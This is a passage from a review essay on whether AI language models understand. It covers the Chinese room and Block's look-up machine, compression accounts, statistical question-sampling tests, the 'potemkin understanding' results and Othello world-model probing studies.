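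The systems' histories complicate the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries record real drops, they include the effects of real air, and the table is directly connected to the objects it describes. Chen and colleagues think this might justify saying that LOOK-UP understands something narrow, but not that it understands gravity. They don't specify EQUATION's history, but they note that its success is evidence that real measurements shaped it somehow. For example, a programmer may have copied the formula from a textbook that was based on experiments.

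They suggest choosing an account of understanding by purpose. For someone who only wants a useful tool, performance matters most, and LOOK-UP is the better tool for the times it lists. A scientist who hopes to learn from a system, as chess players have learned new strategies from programs, will care about its internal model. History and experience are more plausible requirements for an AI therapist or companion. People who choose different accounts could agree on all the facts about an AI psychiatrist but disagree about whether it understands anxiety, and so about whether to let it prescribe drugs.

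### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that good performance is not enough for understanding comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His target was a set of programs, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but a reader can tell that he did not, and Schank's program could give the same answer by drawing on stored information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI".

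He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, of which he cannot read a word. He also has rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives others, and he can follow them by looking only at the symbols' shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another the questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

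1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. A person could run this program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first premise states what strong AI claims, and the thought experiment supports the second. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he thinks degrees are irrelevant here, because the man in the room understands no Chinese at all. He also concludes more generally that a program's rules handle symbols by their form, or syntax, and cannot by themselves supply meaning, or semantics. For example, the man may learn that one symbol follows another without learning that either has anything to do with hamburgers.

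According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand any Chinese. Searle adds that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

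His critics deny that memorising the program would turn the man into the system. The philosopher David Cole points out that someone could ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would come from the program and would not describe the man's height or breakfast. If anything understands these questions, it is a different mind from his, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that this other mind does not exist. The philosopher Jack Copeland similarly argues that if a part of a system does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that the whole does not.

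These objections limit what the argument can prove. It works against the claim that whoever runs the program comes to understand Chinese. But a supporter of strong AI can claim instead that running the program creates something that understands Chinese. The man's failure to understand Chinese does not refute that claim, though the critics have not shown that it is true.

Other critics agree that the room lacks understanding but think a computer in a robot, with cameras and arms, could acquire it. Searle replies that the man would receive the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objects that a man handling symbols inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection to the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every other kind would fail.

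If the argument is sound, it counts against ability-based accounts, because the room answers as well as a native speaker and understands nothing. It also counts against model-based accounts on which the right program is enough, because the man could follow any program without understanding Chinese, however much information about restaurants it contained. Searle extends the point to a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which he imagines the man carrying out with water pipes and valves. He holds that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and that a machine would need equivalent powers. The argument is less of a problem for accounts that require a suitable history or experience, since their defenders can say that the room lacks one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle later described his conclusion in terms of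 consciousness, which the original argument does not directly support.

### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation, including ones that never arise, even if only one of them was intelligent.

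To support this, he imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of some fixed length, such as an hour. People can type only finitely many sentences in an hour, so the conversation could go only finitely many ways. Its designers store a sensible reply for each. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and returns the stored reply. It could pass Turing's test, although it does nothing except look things up.

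Nobody could build the machine, because even if the interrogator had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each of ten turns, the designers would need about 10³⁰ replies. But the argument requires only that such a machine is possible in principle, because an account of what understanding consists in should hold for imaginary systems too.

Block's machine is a LOOK-UP for conversation, and it is a problem mainly for ability-based accounts. Model-based accounts have the intuitive result that the machine does not understand, because a list of replies contains no representation of how restaurants or anything else works. The case therefore challenges fewer accounts than the Chinese room, where the program might contain a rich model of the world. Block was also among the first to defend the systems reply, so he can deny that the look-up machine understands without holding that every program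 lacks understanding.

Someone who holds an ability-based account can answer that the machine fails once the hour is over. If understanding requires an open-ended ability to converse, the machine does not have it, just as LOOK-UP cannot handle a time missing from its table. But the designers could, in principle, store conversations longer than a human life. The answer then works only if understanding depends on how someone would behave in conversations too long for any person to finish.

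### A quick test of competence

Queloz and Beckmann ask what people use the concept of understanding for. People rely on pilots, doctors and teachers, and want to find ones with robust competence, which is a stable and flexible ability to succeed across varied situations. A record of past success is slow to collect, usually covers routine cases, and may belong to someone who will fail when conditions change. It is quicker to ask a doctor to explain her diagnosis, or to say what she would do if the patient were pregnant. According to their Proxy Hypothesis, the concept of understanding developed as an efficient and reliable proxy for robust competence, which helps people decide whom to trust and whom to learn from.

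Other philosophers think competence is all that matters in understanding. Robert Brandom argues that understanding is practical mastery. In his view, a student of mathematics should practise the moves until she can make them correctly, rather than wait for an inner light to go on. Philipp Koralus writes that competence is "what is worth caring about in the notion of understanding", and concludes that we should focus on competence in both people and machines.

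Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence concerns what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding concerns how her mind is organised. Competence can come from things other than understanding. Achilles won battles mainly through strength, speed and trained reflexes, whereas Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had a mental model of their orbits. Two people may also have the same record of success when only one has a mental model that will help her handle a new case. If "understanding" meant competence, people would lose a word for what makes some competence likely to last.

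Brandom has a good answer to part of this. A competent doctor explains diagnoses and says what she would do in other circumstances, so the quick test may just be a well-chosen sample of competence. The Proxy Hypothesis also rests on how useful such a concept would be, which makes it plausible but isn't historical evidence that the concept arose this way.

The disagreement matters less where an evaluator can measure competence directly. She can give an AI model thousands of new problems overnight, which nobody can do with a pilot. But she cannot test it on situations that nobody has foreseen, and it would help to know why the model succeeds, as well as how often, when judging how it would handle those. Koralus could accept this and treat the model's internal workings as evidence about its competence.

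### Understanding as compression

Some computer scientists and mathematicians have proposed defining understanding as compression, which seems easy to measure. In Gregory Chaitin's words, "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this idea with Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three short laws.

The mathematics concerns the length of a description in bits, the zeros and ones a computer would need to store it. Let *D* be the data, *M* a model of them and *L* the length of a description. The model compresses the data if

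*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*)

where *L*(*D*|*M*) is the length of whatever someone still has to record once she has the model, such as its errors. Suppose LOOK-UP's table holds 1,000 distances at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits. If the formula in EQUATION takes 200 bits, and correcting each of its predictions for air resistance and other effects takes 5 bits, the total is 5,200 bits. A bad formula would need long corrections and save little or nothing. In general, a result to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 3 bits for a probability of one in eight and 10 bits for one in 1,024. Good predictions therefore produce short descriptions.

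Queloz and Beckmann accept this connection but deny that compression is understanding. A stenographer could make Brahe's catalogue much shorter by copying it in shorthand, but the copy would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next month, because shorthand exploits patterns in the notation and not the patterns Kepler found in the motion of the planets. A program that makes .zip files similarly uses repeated strings and common symbols without representing what the text is about. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. A short description shows that something has picked up a pattern, but an evaluator still has to find out whether the pattern is in T or only in the way people write about T.

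Even the shortest description of the right subject may be a poor one for some purposes. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single operation, written ↑, which means "not both". This makes the vocabulary as small as possible, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements become almost unreadable. For everyday reasoning, the increase in *L*(*D*|*M*) outweighs the reduction in *L*(*M*). For logicians, however, discovering that one operation is enough was an advance in understanding.

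By their own definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that reflects how things in the domain are related and helps to predict and compress data about it. The idle representation of Newton's law would not count, because the model has to help with prediction. Understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to more data.

People tend to want understanding in the form of a few simple principles, and Queloz and Beckmann attribute this partly to social life. An expert has to demonstrate her understanding in a short conversation, and a teacher has to pass it on. A system trained only to predict accurately has to do neither, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which combines accurate predictions with a model too complicated for people to follow. On this view, a neural network could understand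 the weather without being able to state any principles of meteorology.

A language model may produce a textbook explanation only because its training text contained thousands of similar ones. Queloz and Beckmann list signs of understanding that include clear explanations, success on hard cases, correct answers about what would have been different, and errors that follow a pattern. They argue that these signs are informative because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without a mental model. Language models learn differently, so an evaluator who relies on these signs needs separate evidence that they indicate understanding in models too.

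## Testing understanding by asking questions

Answering questions is the easiest to test of the abilities that an ability-based account might require for understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) bases a definition on it. The definition starts from the scope of understanding, which is a set of questions and how likely each is to come up. "Arithmetic" is too vague to be a scope, because people expect more of a professional mathematician than of a ten-year-old. "Add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers chosen at random between 0 and 1,000,000" is exact, and it covers infinitely many questions. A scope should also include natural rewordings of its questions, so that a system can't pass by learning only one phrasing.

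Every answer gets a score *S* from 0 to 1, and a score of 0 marks the answer as ridiculous. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

E[*S*] ≥ *PG*

Pr[*S* = 0] ≤ *RID*

E[*S*] is the system's average score over the whole scope, and *PG* is the passing grade, for example 0.7. Pr[*S* = 0] is the probability that it answers a randomly drawn question ridiculously, and *RID* is a negligibly small limit on that probability, such as 0.001. A student who dates the start of the First World War to 1912 has made a mistake, but one who puts it in the Bronze Age seems not to know what the war was. The second condition is needed because a few ridiculous answers would barely change the average.

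The score for "I don't know" depends on the question, since it is close to ridiculous as an answer to 1 + 1 but excellent as an answer to a famous unsolved problem. The limit on ridiculous answers is above zero because people who understand a subject still have occasional lapses, and because no finite test could distinguish a system that never gives such answers from one that almost never does.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham intend this as a definition of understanding, not just a way to detect it. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing consists entirely of our idea of its practical effects. Under this definition, LOOK-UP would understand falling objects if its table were large enough. Block intended his conversation machine to make this conclusion unacceptable.

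### How many questions are enough

An evaluator cannot ask every question in a large scope, so she has to draw some at random. If a system gives ridiculous answers at a rate *r*, the probability that it gives none in *n* independent questions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a rate of 1 per cent and 299 questions, this is 0.99^299, or about 0.0495, and for higher rates it is lower. An evaluator who sees no ridiculous answers in 299 questions can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. With 298 questions, her confidence would be just under 95 per cent.

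| Random questions with no ridiculous answer | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A rate of 1 per cent is still far from negligible. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest choosing the limit so that a system has a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without being ridiculous, which makes *RID* about 0.0005. Confirming that a system meets this limit takes roughly 5,800 answers, none of them ridiculous. If the system gives three ridiculous answers, even 10,000 questions are too few. Establishing the average score takes fewer questions. If a system averages 0.9 over 100 questions, its true average is at least 0.81, with the same confidence, and over 1,000 questions that lower bound rises to 0.875.

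Their rule of thumb is to ask 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to check how often the system gives ridiculous answers. If a person has to judge each answer at a cost of $10, the second test costs $100,000, and the developer must pay for it again after retraining the model.

The guarantee holds for any system, whatever its internals, because it depends only on drawing the questions independently. But it covers only the mix of questions in the scope. If a scope on calendars had one question in 5,000 about leap years, a system could give ridiculous answers to all of those and still pass. Someone who needed the system to handle leap years would have to define a different scope.

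Explanations can reduce the number of questions an evaluator needs to ask. Teachers ask pupils to explain their answers because an explanation shows how a pupil would handle similar problems. Leyton-Brown and Shoham treat an explanation as a procedure that answers many questions, so a system that gives a correct one gets credit for questions that nobody asked. In their example, half of the questions in the scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. Once the system has given a correct procedure for multiplying, the evaluator can ask only about literature. Any error in the estimated literature score then has half the effect on the overall average. Halving the error would normally take four times as many questions, so each literature question is worth about four from the original mix.

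This saving assumes that the system actually used the procedure it gave and reliably applies it to every question the procedure covers. To make these assumptions more plausible, the explanation has to take an unambiguous form, such as a formula or a piece of code. Fluent prose is not enough. The paper describes a November 2023 exchange in which ChatGPT was told that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. It was then asked whether B or C started first. The information does not settle this, but ChatGPT explained that because C ended before B, it must have started after B.

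Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial subject, although most could name capital cities well enough to pass. They supported this with examples like the conversation about events, not with a sampled test of the kind they propose. Their conclusion applies to models that are now several generations old.

### Levels of understanding an algorithm

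A single pass mark can't show how deep an understanding goes. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) propose a five-level scale for understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for solving a type of problem. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. It repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and replaces the larger with the remainder, until the remainder is 0.

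| Level | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the algorithm on an easy case | Find the GCD of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show every step | Find the GCD of 462 and 948, with working |
| 3 | State the general procedure | Write a program that works for any two whole numbers |
| 4 | Find a case with a given property, or explain the method to a given audience | Which number below 55 takes the most steps when paired with 55? |
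| 5 | Say what a change would do | Does doubling the larger number always add divisions? |

The answer to the fourth question is 34. The remainders are 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which shrink as slowly as possible, so the method needs eight divisions. The answer to the fifth is no, since 3 and 2 take two divisions, while 6 and 2 take one. A fixed script could pass the first three levels. The last two resemble the questions Woodward uses to explain "grasp", which are about what would have been different.

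Reid and Vempala tested the scale on students taking algorithms courses. They excluded those who said they did not understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half of the questions, which left 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Some answered questions about Euclid's method and the others about the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which calculates the most that a network, such as a system of pipes, can carry from one point to another. The algorithm repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and fills it. Scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth, and doctoral students did significantly better than undergraduates only on the last two. This supports the claim that the scale measures depth of understanding in people.

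GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about equally well, and both beat the older GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4's scores were close to those of the doctoral students, who had a significant advantage only at level 5. The models on average beat the undergraduates at levels 3, 4 and 5. Reid and Vempala warn against concluding that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than undergraduates do, because the sample was small and the students may have been tired.

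The models also had difficulty with different tasks than the students did. Students were better at working through a case than at writing code, but the models were better at writing code, probably because programs for such well-known algorithms are common in their training data. One level 4 task was to invent a network in which Ford–Fulkerson fills exactly six routes. Six of nine students drew the obvious answer, six separate paths side by side, and the other three did not attempt it. No GPT model produced a correct network in any trial, and every network the researchers examined was too small for six routes. Another question was about the true statement that the GCD of three numbers can be found two at a time. GPT-3.5 offered 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample, even though it calculated both sides of the equation as 2.

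A model that passes a higher level on a scale that fits students may lack the abilities at lower levels. For instance, a student who writes a correct program for an algorithm can usually work through an example by hand, but a model that writes the same program may not be able to.

### Why short exams work for people

People trust school exams even though they contain only a few dozen questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that these exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and an exam can target those. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

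Their framework represents an understanding of a concept as a function. The set *X* contains all the texts relevant to the concept, such as poems and possible definitions. An interpretation *f* labels each text 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, *f**, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of texts for which any interpretation in *F*ₕ that matches *f** on every text in *S* is *f** itself. A person who misunderstands the concept would therefore mislabel at least one text in *S*.

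Suppose people misunderstood "haiku" in only two ways, either believing in a 5-8-5 rule or believing that any three-line poem counts. The table also includes an imaginary model that misunderstands "haiku" in a way no person does.

| Is this a haiku? | Correct | 5-8-5 rule | Any three lines | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 poem about a frog | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 poem about a frog | No | Yes | Yes | No |
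| Three lines of free verse | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5-7-5 poem about a train | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The second poem is a keystone set by itself, because both groups of confused people get it wrong. The model gets it right but still rejects a valid haiku about a train. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of error a potemkin, after the fake villages said to have been only façades.

Exams designed for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. A model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions will probably score about 95 per cent on other questions of the same kind, but unless its misunderstandings are like people's, its score is little evidence of how it would do on anything else. Random sampling from the whole scope requires no assumption about how the system misunderstands, which is why it requires so many more questions.

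### Models that define a concept and misapply it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone because they would trust that someone who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 attempts (94.2 per cent).

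The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly in three tasks. In classification, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it produced an instance that met extra conditions. In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong. For classification, the researchers doubled this share because guessing would get half the answers right, so a rate of 1 means that a model did no better than chance.

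| Task | Published potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates for generation and editing are not doubled, so models failed about two fifths of those tasks, rather than one fifth. The detailed results show this. GPT-4o's rate for generating examples in game theory is 0.78, which is seven failures on nine concepts. If that rate were doubled, GPT-4o would have failed on three and a half concepts, which is impossible.

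In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme but, when asked, recognised that the words in its attempt did not rhyme. Results like this undermine the second of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's assumptions about explanations. A correct definition provides a procedure for sorting examples, but an evaluator who therefore gave these models full credit for every example the definition covers would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them.

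Results differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 made no errors when generating or editing examples of psychological biases.

### Disagreeing with itself

A model might misapply a concept because it has a slightly wrong but consistent idea of it, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own text was an example. On average, the answers contradicted the original output about 11 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as an incoherence score of 0.22, twice the rate. The rate was less than 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 32 per cent for GPT-4o. In game theory, Claude 3.5's rate was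 52 per cent (a score of 1.04), slightly worse than chance.

They also designed a test that needs no human markers. It starts with a question that the model has answered correctly from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects. The model writes five related questions, answers them, and then writes an altered version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model grades both versions in new queries. Rejecting an original answer or accepting an altered one counts as a potemkin. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then rejected that answer.

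The average rate on this test was 0.62, or about 31 per cent before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that if the model rejects an answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and either error shows a misunderstanding. The test also misses any wrong answer that the model mistakenly accepts.

But a model can make a slip in grading without misunderstanding the concept, just as a teacher who knows her subject perfectly will mark a few of a hundred scripts wrongly. In the framework, a misunderstanding is a fixed way of labelling texts, so it should produce the same error on similar questions, while a slip should not. The test does not check whether errors recur. It also counts a potemkin when the model tries to make an answer wrong, accidentally leaves it correct and then rightly accepts it. The 31 per cent is better described as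 a rate of inconsistency, caused by an unknown mixture of misunderstandings, slips and failed attempts to make answers wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl expected measures of the same construct to correlate, so the scores give another reason to doubt that the two tests measure one property. Across the nine models, the correlation between the incoherence score and the automatic potemkin rate is about −0.5. Gemini 2.0 has one of the lowest incoherence scores (0.09) and the highest potemkin rate (0.86), while Claude 3.5 has nearly the highest incoherence score (0.61) and the lowest potemkin rate (0.36). Nine models are too few to establish a negative relation, but these results provide no evidence that the two scores rise together.

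### People who recite definitions

Calling a model's errors "potemkins" implies that people who passed the same keystone would not make them. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They present selected errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of these examples are convincing, but the strangest errors can't show how many of the other errors a person would avoid.

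Definitions are also a weak keystone for people. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to use it. A student who can recite that a strictly dominant strategy is "always better than others, regardless of opponents" may fail to find one in a table of payoffs. If so, a definition does not meet the paper's own requirement for a keystone set, and some of the models' errors are ones that people also make. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition. In a further analysis, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before counting it as having passed the keystone, and its performance on the remaining examples improved only modestly. This answers part of the objection, but people would have to take the longer test to show whether it is a keystone for them.

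The tasks also differ in how closely they fit the framework. An interpretation labels texts as valid or invalid, so only a labelling error is strictly a potemkin. A reader may recognise every Shakespearean sonnet but be unable to write one. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is an example, since the model labelled its own attempt correctly.

The generation tasks also added conditions that had little to do with the concept. A model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a text about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or build a game in which every payoff was a different number. These conditions are task demands in Hu and Frank's sense, and a model that understood the concept could still fail to meet one of them.

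Classification is the fairest of the three tasks, but its answer key is questionable for psychological biases. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority opinion of three psychologists as the correct answers. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone, and the psychologists judged whether he showed "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that others have selfish motives. A model that agreed with an outvoted psychologist would be marked wrong. Every model's published rate on these posts was at least 0.62. The rates for game theory, where the answers are much less open to opinion, were between 0.18 and 0.53.

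The game theory results are therefore the strongest evidence in the study. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the seven models, misclassified about 9 per cent of the examples of concepts it had defined correctly, and Qwen2-VL misclassified about 27 per cent. This is a real gap between explaining a concept and applying it, but it is much smaller than the headline rates suggest, and its size among economics students is unknown.

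### Recognising a belief and predicting from it

Later work has looked for similar gaps in other subjects. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models can detect when a term appears in the wrong context, but they often miss that a definition is incomplete and reject some correct definitions. This matters for the choice of keystone, because a model that writes a good definition may be unable to tell a good definition from a bad one.

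In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. They distinguish recognising a mental state from using it to predict or judge behaviour. One of their four benchmarks, SimpleToM, has short stories in which a character lacks some information, such as a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. A model has to say whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

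Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted her behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The model was making a systematic error, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew about the milk would do. Saxena and colleagues found mistakes of that kind among the models' remaining failures. When a reminder drew the model's attention to what the character knew, its accuracy rose to 63.2 per cent. The model could nearly always have supplied that information itself, so part of its failure was not using what it had recognised. But even with the reminder, it did only about 13 points better than guessing, and its predictions remained much less accurate than its recognition of her state of mind.

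Other kinds of help had uneven effects. Showing Llama solved examples improved its predictions of behaviour to 66 per cent, but its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14 per cent. The gap also depended on the benchmark. On another set of stories, it ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying mental states than at recognising them. All three models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading systems.

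### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the potemkin design to stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules are unfamiliar, so a model is less likely to succeed by reciting a textbook definition, although at least some of these models had trained on the puzzles.

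Besides the usual task, each model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The five models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles on the usual task, but passed all five other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. The models also ranked differently. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the usual task but passed all five other tests on 38.6 per cent of puzzles, about the same as Claude and nearly twice as many as MiniMax M2.5.

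Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). The models did better than this kind of calculation predicts from their separate scores, because a puzzle that is hard in one test tends to be hard in the others. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, each model passed all five tests on between 1 and 8 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual way, but they did not give people the other five tests, so these figures also lack a human comparison.

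Beger and colleagues also compared the programs the models wrote with the models' other answers. When a program worked on the original examples and another answer to the same puzzle was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time. The researchers describe this as models contradicting a rule they have stated correctly. But if a program follows the intended rule, any answer that breaks the rule must disagree with it, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. The models also took each test in a new session, without seeing the program, and had to infer the rule again. An error may mean that a model misapplied the rule, or that it inferred a different one the second time.

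A further experiment compared testing several uses of a rule once each with testing one use repeatedly. It used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. Giving the model each of the five tests once revealed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while giving it a single test five times did so in 20.2 per cent. Varying the tests therefore seems to reveal more failures, but most of the advantage comes from the test in which the model invents a pair. Without that test, the figures are 15 and 14.4 per cent.

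Repeating the tests had a clearer effect. When Beger and colleagues drew ten new versions of the tests for each of these 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least one version for 15 of the puzzles, so its earlier success was weak evidence that it could use the rules reliably. A single pass rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 95 per cent, by the same calculation that requires 299 questions to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

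## Looking for understanding inside the model

On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representation, so an evaluator has to examine how a system reaches its answers. Evaluators who hold an ability-based account may also do this, because it helps them predict how the system will handle questions they have not asked.

Researchers usually look for a world model, which Chen and colleagues describe as a representation that preserves the structure of its target. A metro map, for example, preserves the order of the stations and the connections between lines but not the distances, so it is good for planning a train journey but poor for deciding whether to walk. Evaluators therefore have to say which relations they expect a world model to preserve. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa also expects a world model to be stable, and flexible enough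 to support reasoning in unfamiliar conditions.

Researchers usually argue that a system has a world model in three steps. First, they use a probe to find information about the target in the system's activity. Next, they change that activity, which is called an intervention, to show that the system uses the information. Finally, they compare the structure of what they found with the structure of the target. Experiments on the board game Othello show how much each step can establish and how it can go wrong.

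### Finding the board

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. A player places a disc to trap one or more of her opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" doesn't directly give the colour of the disc on each square, because a disc may have changed colour several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that began with C5,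 one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity values, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A more complex probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, but it might have computed the board from traces of the moves rather than read a board the network had already computed. Li and colleagues therefore trained a complex probe of the same kind on a network with random weights, where it was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time, so a probe can do much better than guessing even when the network has learned nothing. The evidence that the trained network represents the board is therefore the drop in error from 26 to 1.7 per cent,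 rather than the low error rate alone.

A failed probe can also mislead. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because researchers had trained them to identify whether a disc was black or white. The network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to her opponent, so the same black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. Linear probes trained to identify "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. If Nanda and colleagues had looked only for black and white, they might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

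### Changing the board

A network might not use the information that an accurate probe finds in it, as with the small language models that encoded answers they never gave. To test for use, Li and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished games and altered the network's activity until the probe reported one disc differently. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity unchanged. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, so the network can't have been relying on similar games from its training. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a fixed pattern of activity.

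These results are strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but not that it always depends on one. The network processes a text in successive stages, called layers. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the correct legal moves before the layer where their probes could read the whole board. Changing the represented board still changed the network's moves late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. The network may therefore combine the board with a quicker method, such as checking which squares are still empty, since most empty squares are legal moves late in a game.

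An intervention can also fail even when the network uses the information. Li and colleagues had to alter several layers in succession because later layers partly restored the original disc. If they had altered only one layer, they might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the information about the board.

The comparison of structures is the least secure step for Othello. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, plotted the patterns of activity that stand for the 64 squares and found that neighbouring squares lay close together, in rough rows and columns. But Li and colleagues had seen a weaker, more jumbled grid in a network with random weights, so some of the resemblance to the board may come from the method. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge this and say they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement.

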